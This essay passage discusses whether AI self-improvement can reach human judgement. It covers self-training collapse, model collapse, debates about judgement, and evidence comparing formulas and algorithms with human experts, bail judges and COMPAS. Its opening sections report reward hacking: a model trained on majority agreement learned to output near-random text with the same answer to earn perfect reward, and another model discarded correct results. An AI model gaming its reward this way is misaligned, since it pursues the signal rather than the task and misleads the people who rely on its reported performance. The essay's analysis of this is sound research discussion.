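The arithmetic predicts a modest rise and a slow decline, but both have been larger in experiments. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematical language model with 7 billion weights without an answer key. At each step, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times, and training rewarded every answer that agreed with the majority. They ran the experiment on three sets of problems and tested the model on competition problems from outside those sets.

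At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the model it started from. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with the correct answers kept improving.

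The reward jumped at about the moment accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. If all 32 answers are the same, they all match the majority, so the model earned a perfect reward. The training procedure was working as designed, since it had only ever rewarded agreement, not correctness. At first the model increased agreement by solving problems, but giving the same answer every time was an easier way to do it.

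*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model, smaller than Shafayat's, that learned to discard correct results it had worked out for science questions. On one question about preparing a sugar solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, it reached the correct result in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer.

The same failure seems to occur in other experiments. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), accuracy under majority-vote training fell sharply in three models, although a variant that also used rephrased versions of each question remained stable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that a model can compute for itself, some based on agreement between its answers and others on its confidence in them. All of them raised performance and then lowered it. The timing of the collapse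 depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, and little on engineering choices.

Small changes can postpone or avoid the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could stop training near the peak by testing the model on 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174 with known answers, which showed them when the internal check had stopped working. Two other changes needed no known answers. Training was stable when they took the majority answers from the original model and left them fixed, though the results were only about as good as before. When they trained on the third of the problems with the clearest majorities, the model roughly matched one trained with correct answers on the full set. That result counts against a strict version of the view that a system can improve only what it can check. The collapse came much later in that experiment, and they do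 not claim to have ruled it out.

### Why wrong votes can do less harm than expected

The voting example treats each question separately, but a training step uses hundreds of questions to adjust one shared set of weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this changes the conclusion. In the models they measured, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest. A few wrong labels therefore do little damage if each pushes the weights in a different direction, because their effects largely cancel out.

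To test this, they measured the cosine between the average change that a set of labels would make to the weights and the change that correct labels would make. A cosine of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers reversed 20% of the correct labels at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they used a rule based on answer length to choose the same share, it fell to 0.29. At 31% it was slightly negative, so training would have begun to make the model worse. Errors from majority voting behaved like the random ones.

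This has a visible effect on accuracy. Wilson and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights for 20 steps on its own majority answers, then tested it on 134 hard mathematics problems it had not trained on. The model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them before training. After training it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. Song and colleagues had said that learning easier problems might indirectly help a model with harder ones, but they found no sign of this in their own experiments. The new result appears to show it. If so, the error ε is not always small, and a model can gain more than its check on any single question would suggest.

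The model still learned more from correct answers. On 500 test problems, single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with majority labels and 26.2 with correct ones. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 tries rose by only 2.6 points with majority labels, compared with 9.9 with correct ones. Self-training had mostly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would previously have reached by voting. The runs were also much shorter than the one in which Shafayat's model collapsed, and the randomness of the model's output was already rising sharply after step 15.

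Wilson and colleagues expect training on a model's own labels to fail when the model makes the same error on many questions, as with a common misconception. In lending, for example, a model's unrelated mistakes about individual applicants may cancel out in training. But if it underestimates all self-employed applicants, those mistakes all push its weights in the same direction, and more applications won't correct the error.

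### Training on generated text

Researchers also use "model collapse" for a somewhat different problem, which arises when a model learns to imitate an earlier model's text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models trains only on the output of the last, the rarer features of the original data disappear first and later models drift away from the original. This can happen even if nobody rewards the wrong thing. If a condition affects one patient in 100, a random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing no case of it. A model that learned only from a sample with no cases would not learn to generate one, so the next model's training data would contain none either.

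Errors also accumulate when each program learns only from the previous one's output. Suppose a program estimates people's average height from 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 7 cm, so its typical error is 0.7 cm. It then generates 100 artificial heights around its estimate, with the same spread, and a second program estimates the average from those alone. If this process repeats, each generation adds a new error to the earlier ones, and after 100 generations the typical error is 0.7 × √100 = 7 cm.

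Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the collapse comes from discarding the real data. When they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. Likewise, in the height example, if every program learns from the original measurements and everything its predecessors generated, each new batch has less influence than the last, and the typical error never exceeds 0.7 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.9 cm.

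Developers do not usually delete their human text, so the reply greatly weakens the prediction that generated text will ruin future models. But it doesn't show that a model can improve by imitating itself. Even in the best case, the hundredth program's estimate is slightly worse than the first's. Shafayat and colleagues add that it is unclear how far findings about imitation apply to models that learn from rewards.

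### Easier checks and outside checks

Optimists can accept most of this and reply that good checks are common. A person may need days to find a fault in a program and a minute to confirm that the repair works. Many mathematical and engineering problems are also easier to check than to solve, and a model that can check answers it cannot yet reliably produce can learn from those checks. Checks can also come from outside the model. A computer can run its code, a laboratory can test the material it designed, and later events can show whether its forecasts were right.

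He and colleagues think such external rewards may avoid the limits of internal ones. Some of these rewards compare a model's predictions with existing text that it did not write. Others use tasks that are easier to check than to do. When they tried the second kind, a model kept improving without the collapse they saw elsewhere, though they call this evidence preliminary. Some coding agents even improve by changing their own code without seeing any task scores, but people can confirm the improvement only by testing the agents.

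These replies rebut the claim that self-improvement must soon stop, but the verifier still determines what the system learns. A program can pass all 50 tests in a suite and still fail on a case the suite doesn't cover, and a system that trains against the suite for long enough will tend to find such programs. For many decisions, the outside check is also slow or missing. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

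### Keeping people in the process

People can supply some of the missing checks. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should stop trying to remove people from AI research and instead build systems that do research with them. Under this approach, which they call co-improvement, people and AI would choose problems, design tests, run experiments and study errors together, and each would learn from the other.

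They expect this to be both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. Past advances in AI, they say, came from combinations of new data and new methods, which researchers found only after many wrong turns. One was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, together with AlexNet, the neural network that learned from it. An AI system and a person with different strengths in this work should find the next one sooner together than either would alone. On safety, they argue that an autonomous system could pursue a poor specification of what people want, and that people who take part at every step have more chances to correct it. They note that Silver and Sutton admit that learning from experience "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene".

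Weston and Foerster present an argument and a research agenda, but no experiment comparing the two approaches. Their argument for safety seems stronger than their argument for speed. Having a person approve each step slows a system that can run thousands of experiments overnight, and the case for keeping her involved depends on how often her judgement improves the result.

It also depends on whether she can still judge the work. Song and colleagues found that when the checker stayed the same and the model producing the answers improved, the gap shrank, because the remaining errors were harder to spot. Something similar could happen when people do the checking. Weston and Foerster would use AI to strengthen the human side as well, for example by asking it to find flaws in its own designs. This may work, but the person would then be relying on the system's account of its own faults, which she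 would also need a way to check. Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people on every measure eventually. If it does, people may be better able to say what they want than to judge whether the system's answer is right.

### What would refute the view

The weak form of this view is that useful information must come from outside the model. This is nearly impossible to refute, because every language model starts with a huge amount of human text, and any later gain might come from something it learned there. The stronger claim, that a model cannot go far beyond what it can check, is testable.

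To test this view, researchers could train a model only on its own judgements, without using correct answers even to choose settings or decide when to stop. They would then test it on new questions from a field in which models tend to make the same mistakes. The view would be wrong if the model kept improving over many rounds, became more accurate than its original version could by voting over many tries, and matched a similar model trained on correct answers. The 13 repaired majorities go some way towards such a result, but they came from 20 steps of training in mathematics, where wrong answers are unusually scattered.

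The test would also need models from several developers. Most of the training experiments described here used Qwen models, and Wilson and colleagues warn that these improve even when their rewards are unrelated to correctness.

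## The case that judgement is more than accuracy on defined tasks

AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go, and even the models that collapsed during self-training had a set question to answer. People had already chosen what these systems were deciding and what would count as success. Some writers think that making those choices is a large part of judgement, so a machine could beat every expert on a defined task and still lack it. Some of these writers expect machines to decide worse than people wherever nobody has defined the task in advance. Others think people should make certain decisions even if machines would make them better.

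### Deciding and choosing

In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist best known for the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, published a book against letting computers make important decisions. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation that people can eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

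Suppose a hospital has one free bed in intensive care and two patients who need it. A program could estimate how much the bed would raise each patient's chance of survival and give it to the one who would gain more. A doctor might also consider one patient's small children, or her own promise to the other's family that she would not give up on him. The hospital could give each of these a weight in the program, but then the program would only be carrying out a choice made by whoever set the weights.

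Weizenbaum argued that people should never leave important decisions to computers, because such decisions involve choosing, choosing well takes compassion and wisdom, and computers will always lack both. "Always" is hard to defend, since it means that no later design could supply them. But he did not rest his case on machines being incapable. According to a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, he attacked some uses of AI, not its possibility. A program that reached the same verdicts as good judges would probably not have changed his mind.

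The same slide retells his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think moral objections were enough, so they suggested an alternative, the widespread use of landmines. They had found a better method for a purpose they should have questioned. The story is a good example of calculation replacing choice, but the scientists had ordinary human emotions, so having emotions is clearly not enough for choosing well.

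### Reckoning and judgement

In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, distinguished judgement from "reckoning", his term for what computers do. A reckoning system manipulates representations, such as words or pixel values, in ways that make sense to people, but it does not understand what the representations are about. Judgement, in Smith's sense, requires a system to know the difference between appearance and reality and to hold itself answerable to reality.

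Smith starts from how much any description leaves out. drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example from the book, in which the number of islands in a group depends on how large an outcrop must be to count as one. Because descriptions are always incomplete and often wrong, someone who relies on a description has to go by the world instead when the two disagree. Smith calls this deferring. He argues that current systems have only their representations and can't tell them apart from the things represented, so they can't defer and therefore don't judge.

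Smith illustrates this with a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and Smith objects that it has no way of understanding that anything has changed. Its description of the target, "what is in the drive", fits both sticks.

A person could fall for the same trick, since there may be nothing to notice at the moment of copying. But once she hears about the swap, she understands that the file is on the wrong stick and looks for the right one. Smith's argument holds only if machines lack this ability to keep track of a thing separately from its descriptions. An engineer could have the computer check the stick's serial number, but that is one more description, and a better trickster would copy it too. It isn't clear how many such checks a system would need before it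 made sense to say that it was keeping track of the stick itself.

Smith's account fits some failures of self-improvement well. The mathematical model that earned a perfect reward by giving the same final answer to nearly every question checked its answers only against one another, so nothing outside them could show that they were wrong. The account fits less well with a coding agent that runs its program and revises its diagnosis when the program crashes, because that agent, at least in its behaviour, uses an outside result to correct its view of the problem.

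Smith also meant more by judgement than this. He compared it to practical wisdom, and the University of Toronto describes it as thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A blogger at drossbucket is unsure when Smith is describing a particular mechanism and when he is sketching something for future theorists to fill in. This matters for testing his account. An experiment could show whether a system keeps track of objects, but it is much harder to say what would show that the system is committed to them.

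### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists have asked when experience improves judgement, which is a more testable question. Robin Hogarth distinguished kind environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is absent or biased (Learning Spy, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). A meteorologist works in a kind environment because she finds out the next day whether her forecast of rain was right. Chess is an even kinder environment because its rules never change.

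Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. He gave many of them typhoid this way, and each new case made him more confident in his predictions.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein used Hogarth's idea when they tried to settle a long dispute about experts. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

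Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could spot babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and found a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is no guide to whether an intuition is correct, because correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same.

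The same person can also be an expert at one task and not at another. A financial analyst may be good at predicting whether a company's products will sell but have no skill in predicting whether its shares are underpriced. If public information could reliably predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

### What this means for machines

Machines learn well under much the same conditions as people. Go's fixed rules and clear results helped AlphaGo Zero for the same reasons they help a human player. In a wicked environment, more practice can make a machine worse, as it did the physician. A system trained on his ward's records would have learned that his hunches were excellent predictors. If the hospital had then used it to choose which tongues he should feel, the new records would have seemed to confirm this.

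People who make real decisions get the same poor feedback that AI systems do, so the lack of good feedback is not a reason to favour human judgement. If nobody can learn from experience whether a merger was wise, an executive with thirty years of mergers behind her may have gained more confidence than skill.

The two conditions do not limit people and machines equally. Neither can learn regularities that an environment lacks, but a machine can get more practice by combining records from far more cases than one person will ever see. Suppose 5% of a bank's borrowers default, but 7% of those who have changed address twice in a year. A loan officer who has followed 200 borrowers from each group would expect 10 defaults in one and 14 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. With records of 20,000 from each group, the bank would expect 1,000 and 1,400, and chance almost never produces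 a gap that large.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly beat people in two different situations. When cues are weak, algorithms find them more easily and apply them more consistently. When an environment is almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains at an airport, people do worse because their attention sometimes lapses. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms should replace loan officers in approving personal loans. The first finding rather undercuts the idea that people have the advantage wherever the world is hard to predict.

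Klein's side of the debate established that algorithms need a good deal of preparation. Someone has to be confident that the list of variables is adequate, have a reliable measure of success and enough similar cases, and expect conditions to stay roughly as they are. The algorithm also has to be worth its cost. Meeting these requirements takes much of what Weizenbaum and Smith called judgement, since a person usually has to decide whether a new case resembles the old ones. Klein regarded the ability to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar as a mark of real expertise. Firefighters have never practised for a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its structural supports, but a good commander who enters one may realise that her experience no longer applies.

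People can also make an environment kinder. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019) that engineers must build kind systems. A bank could approve a random few of the applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay. It would lose money on some of those loans, and a similar experiment in medicine or criminal justice might be indefensible.

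### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think no improvement in AI's design can overcome certain limits, including what people are willing to let a system try. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people found uses for them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI's abilities to stop improving, but in a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving itself. A drug trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, however capable the system that designed it. They also point to air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

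Other limits come from unpredictability. Kapoor's doctoral research concerned AI's limited ability to predict events in the social sciences, and the Carnegie Endowment says that he and Narayanan found major methodological flaws in studies of civil war. They suspect that trained people, working in teams with simple software, already forecast geopolitical events about as well as the available information allows. They call the remaining error irreducible. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.22 on average, so a superhuman machine could improve on it by only 0.01. A faster machine has far more to gain in chess, where the difficulty is computing what follows from a position.

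Better polls could move this floor by helping forecasters tell safe elections from close ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and expect better data and training to help people as well as machines.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools and training, not only on biology. Their reply answers the point about evolution, but it does not show that people with tools are close to the limit. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, predicts that Narayanan and Kapoor will be wrong about forecasting and persuasion.

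Even if they are right about unpredictability, their argument is against machines greatly exceeding people, not matching them. If good human forecasters are already close to the lowest achievable error, a machine has to do only slightly better than an average forecaster to join them, and it may do so more cheaply. Narayanan himself seems to expect people to hand over a great deal of decision-making. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he has described a future in which chief executives could defer to AI on most of their big decisions. His main claim is that this will change the world slowly. In a July 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he again said that the effects would take decades and that people would have considerable say in them.

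### Can a test detect judgement?

Functionalists, who define mental abilities by what they do rather than what they are made of, can answer Weizenbaum and Smith that if judgement improves decisions, people who have it must decide better in some cases than people who don't. A machine that did equally well in those cases would have whatever they required. If no possible case could reveal a difference between those with judgement and those without it, then judgement doesn't affect how good decisions are.

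They can also point to chess, which people once thought needed intuition that no machine could have. Researchers later estimated that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and the psychologist Herbert Simon concluded that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The list of things that only people can do has since become much shorter. In November 2026, Zvi reported in the newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. I. J. Good suggested that people say "judgement" when they can't follow the logic of a decision, which would explain why the list keeps shrinking.

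*How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* argues that, over this history, people have narrowed what they mean by intelligence more than machines have risen to it. For example, playing a game came to mean making legal moves in order to win, though there is more than that to playing poker with friends. This is a fair complaint about how people use the word "intelligence", but a functionalist could reply that the machine still wins the game.

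Another reason the history is weaker evidence than it looks is that the items machines have crossed off the list tend to be those with a dependable check. The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. We can infer less from this kind of progress about decisions that have no such check. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a technical paper's remark that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". That claim may be true for code but not for a company's strategy.

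But functionalists are right that anyone who says machines decide worse has to be willing to test that claim. Smith's view is testable if it predicts that a system will fail to notice when its description of a situation no longer fits, or will carry on as before after someone points this out. Researchers have begun giving AI agents open-ended research and business decisions, where such failures ought to appear. If a system passed these tests and a follower of Smith still said that it did not really judge, the disagreement would no longer be about accuracy.

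### Decisions that someone should answer for

The remaining claim is moral and does not depend on machines making worse decisions than people. It usually rests on accountability. Someone whom a decision could send to prison or deprive of income can demand reasons from whoever made it, appeal, and expect the person responsible to face some consequence if the decision was careless. A machine can produce reasons and a court can overturn its decisions, but the machine does not obviously bear the consequences. The agency that uses it can bear them, which may be enough if a named official is responsible for the decisions.

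Accuracy still matters here, because it determines how many extra errors result from insisting on a human decision. Suppose human officials get 130 of every 1,000 benefit claims wrong and a machine gets 100 wrong. Keeping the decision with officials then means 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000, and some of those will leave people without money they are owed. Someone might accept extra errors like these in prison sentencing but not in reading X-rays. Weizenbaum's "never" implies accepting them however many there are.

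Being answerable for a decision is also different from being able to explain it. The nurses who recognised sick babies could not at first describe the cues they used, but few people would call them unaccountable for that. Answerability may also improve decisions. Kahneman and Klein observe that people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know where their expertise ends, and suggest that the personal risk may be part of the reason.

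Letting a machine decide and having a person approve the result is a compromise, but the person may exercise little judgement. An official who approves 300 recommendations a day, for example, may be formally answerable for all of them but have judged hardly any. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *New Paper*, note that people can tolerate less reliable tools when someone reviews the output. But Kahneman and Klein, who also want people to supervise algorithms, cite evidence that human operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

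## How accurate human decision-makers are

Requiring a human to make a decision reduces accuracy only if a machine would have decided better, so the argument about who should be accountable for decisions depends partly on how well people make them now. Psychologists began measuring this long before anyone trained a language model, and they often found that people were less accurate than formulas, even ones simple enough to work out by hand.

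### Formulas against experts

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of making predictions, such as whether a parolee would commit another crime or how well a student would do at college. In the clinical method, a professional considers the case and forms an opinion. In the mechanical method, someone puts the facts into a formula or looks them up in a table. The mechanical method did about as well as the professionals or better in nearly every study, although it ignored most of what an experienced person notices.

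Later reviews also favored mechanical prediction, which uses a formula or algorithm, over clinical prediction, which relies on a professional's judgment. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and called the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis of those studies in 2000. The mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) later reviewed 67 studies of mental health professionals and found that statistical methods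 were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous ones.

The experts roughly matched the formulas in about half of Grove's studies, so they were not incompetent. But a formula costs almost nothing to use, which is a reason to prefer it when the two are equally accurate.

In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes found that simple linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results, beat clinical intuition even when nobody had worked out the best weights. The weights could come from someone's hunch or from a statistical model of an expert's past predictions.

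A formula that imitates an expert can predict more accurately than the expert because it leaves out her inconsistency. Suppose half of the variation in an admissions officer's scores comes from a sensible weighing of grades and references, and the other half from her mood, the order of the files and other things unrelated to the applicants. If the sensible part alone would have a correlation of 0.50 with students' later results (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), her actual scores have a correlation of only 0.50/√2, or about 0.35. A formula that applies her usual weighting to the same grades and references removes the random part and brings the correlation back to 0.50.

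Someone still has to choose and collect the facts that go into the formula. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) note that earlier reviews found people effective at gathering information and less effective at combining it into a decision.

Meehl thought a person should sometimes overrule the formula. In his famous example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always goes on this day of the week, but a clinician knows that the man has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the clinician should predict that he will stay at home.

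The example works because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have evidence this clear and so can rarely justify departing from a valid formula, as the article *Paul Meehl* explains. A parole officer who thinks a prisoner sounds sincere has learned something the formula omits, but sincerity is hard to judge and may be a weak predictor of reoffending. If she overrides the formula for every such impression, she will be using the clinical method again.

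### How much professionals disagree

Inconsistency between people harms accuracy as much as inconsistency within one person. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call it "noise" in their 2021 book of that title and describe a way to measure it. In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same cases to many of its professionals, who judge them separately. The audit works even if nobody knows the right answer. If two underwriters price the same policy at $9,500 and $16,700, at least one of them is badly wrong.

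At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two quotes. Among the company's claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, the median difference was 43%.

The book also discusses a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges read the same 16 invented cases. The judges unanimously agreed on prison in only three of the cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Real trials give judges more information than a short description does, though it isn't obvious that this would bring their sentences closer together.

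Noise adds to error in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the judges' average error, and noise is the standard deviation of their judgements of the same case. An average difference of 3.8 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. If the judges' average sentence were always right, their bias would be zero and their average squared error would be 3.4², or about 11.6. A rule that gave every defendant two years too many would have no noise and an average squared error of 4.

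By this measure the rule is far more accurate, even though it is too harsh on everyone and would make the same mistake in every court that used it. Courts could also reduce noise by having four judges sentence each defendant independently and taking the average. The noise would halve to 1.7 years and the squared error would fall to about 2.9, lower than the rule's, but few courts could afford this.

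### Bail, where half the evidence is missing

Noise audits show how much people disagree, but checking whether they are right requires comparing their decisions with outcomes. Bail is a good case to study because American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends mainly on predicting what the defendant would do if released.

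Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of these cases to predict, from age, current charge and criminal record, whether a released defendant would fail to return to court. New York law tells judges to consider this risk. The researchers then simulated letting the algorithm choose whom to release. Missed court appearances fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, the share in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances.

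These figures depend on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Court records can't show that, just as a bank's records can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose a judge jails a young man because he threatened a witness in the corridor, which nobody wrote down. On paper he looks like the young men she released, most of whom returned to court. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would rate him as safe, and the data would contain no evidence that it was wrong.

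Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Courts in New York assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 10 that the algorithm considers riskiest, as if it had jailed them. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. All 160 were actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 fail to return to court and only 9 of the algorithm's do, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail.

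This method can only test the effect of making a lenient judge stricter, not of releasing people whom every judge would have jailed. The largest simulated reductions in jailing require releasing people whom judges did jail, so the evidence that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain.

Judges may also have had goals other than preventing missed court dates. A judge who cares mostly about violence might accept more missed dates in return for fewer assaults, and comparing her with an algorithm that predicts only missed dates would make her look worse than she is. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the algorithm's gains included reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

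A self-improving system that took over the decisions would create its own selective-labels problem. It would jail the defendants it thought dangerous and never see what they would have done if released, so it would have no evidence when it was wrong about them. More cases would not help, because each new batch would lack outcomes for the same kind of defendant. Human judges now supply some of the missing evidence by disagreeing with one another. Their inconsistency makes them less accurate, but it also makes it possible to measure their accuracy, because a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and what those defendants do can reveal the strict judge's mistakes.

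### Amateurs against a commercial risk score

Many courts already use risk scores, often from commercial products. One of these, COMPAS, had been used to assess over a million offenders since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online, who presumably had no expertise in criminal justice. Each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants from a pool of 1,000 in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave age, sex, the charge and past offences, but not race.

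The amateurs were right about 62% of the time on average, and 67% when the researchers pooled their answers. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which according to Dressel and Farid used 137 pieces of information. COMPAS's maker, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 concern defendants' needs and aren't used to predict risk. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why COMPAS was no more accurate than the two-factor formula.

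Untrained people have predicted reoffending about as accurately as software, but under conditions that were unusually favourable to people. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment under the same conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got almost the same result, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' own simple statistical model. Participants learned after every prediction whether it had been right, which judges almost never do. About half of the defendants had reoffended, so participants did not have to allow for reoffending being rare. The descriptions of defendants contained little besides the most important facts.

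Lin and colleagues then changed the conditions. Across all their experiments, they collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. When asked about violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, participants were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% accurate without it. COMPAS and the statistical model were both 89% accurate. Participants had repeatedly seen the 11% figure but still predicted far too much violence. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* calls this a natural mistake, since most people who have recently been violent do not reoffend.

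Someone who predicted that nobody would commit a violent crime would also be right 89% of the time, so a better test is whether a forecaster can tell which defendants are riskier than others. Using a dataset from a southwestern state, the researchers gave participants 10 extra facts about each defendant, such as employment and drug use. The half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of the defendants who went back to prison, when a random half would contain 50%. The half that an existing risk checklist rated riskiest contained 74%, and the figure for the researchers' own model was 80%.

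The extra facts improved the model's ranking but did little for people's, which is consistent with people being better at collecting information than at combining it. Bansak reanalyzed Dressel and Farid's data and found that even there, statistical methods gave better probabilities than the amateurs did, a difference that didn't show up when answers were only counted as right or wrong.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

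A judge usually sees the algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it, so a fairer question might be whether her corrections help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this in a working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using data from a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the country to use risk scores for bail. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that a judge would not look less accurate just for being more lenient. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

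Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among people released by 2.4 percentage points on average. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They had similar demographics, politics and years of experience to their colleagues, and overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Their use of information that the algorithm didn't have seems to have set them apart. When Angelova and colleagues built a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone, the better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so they were adding something useful.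 The weaker judges did worse than theirs, as Dawes would have predicted.

In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges reported giving more to race and other demographic facts. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable improvement in results. Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence for these explanations as suggestive.

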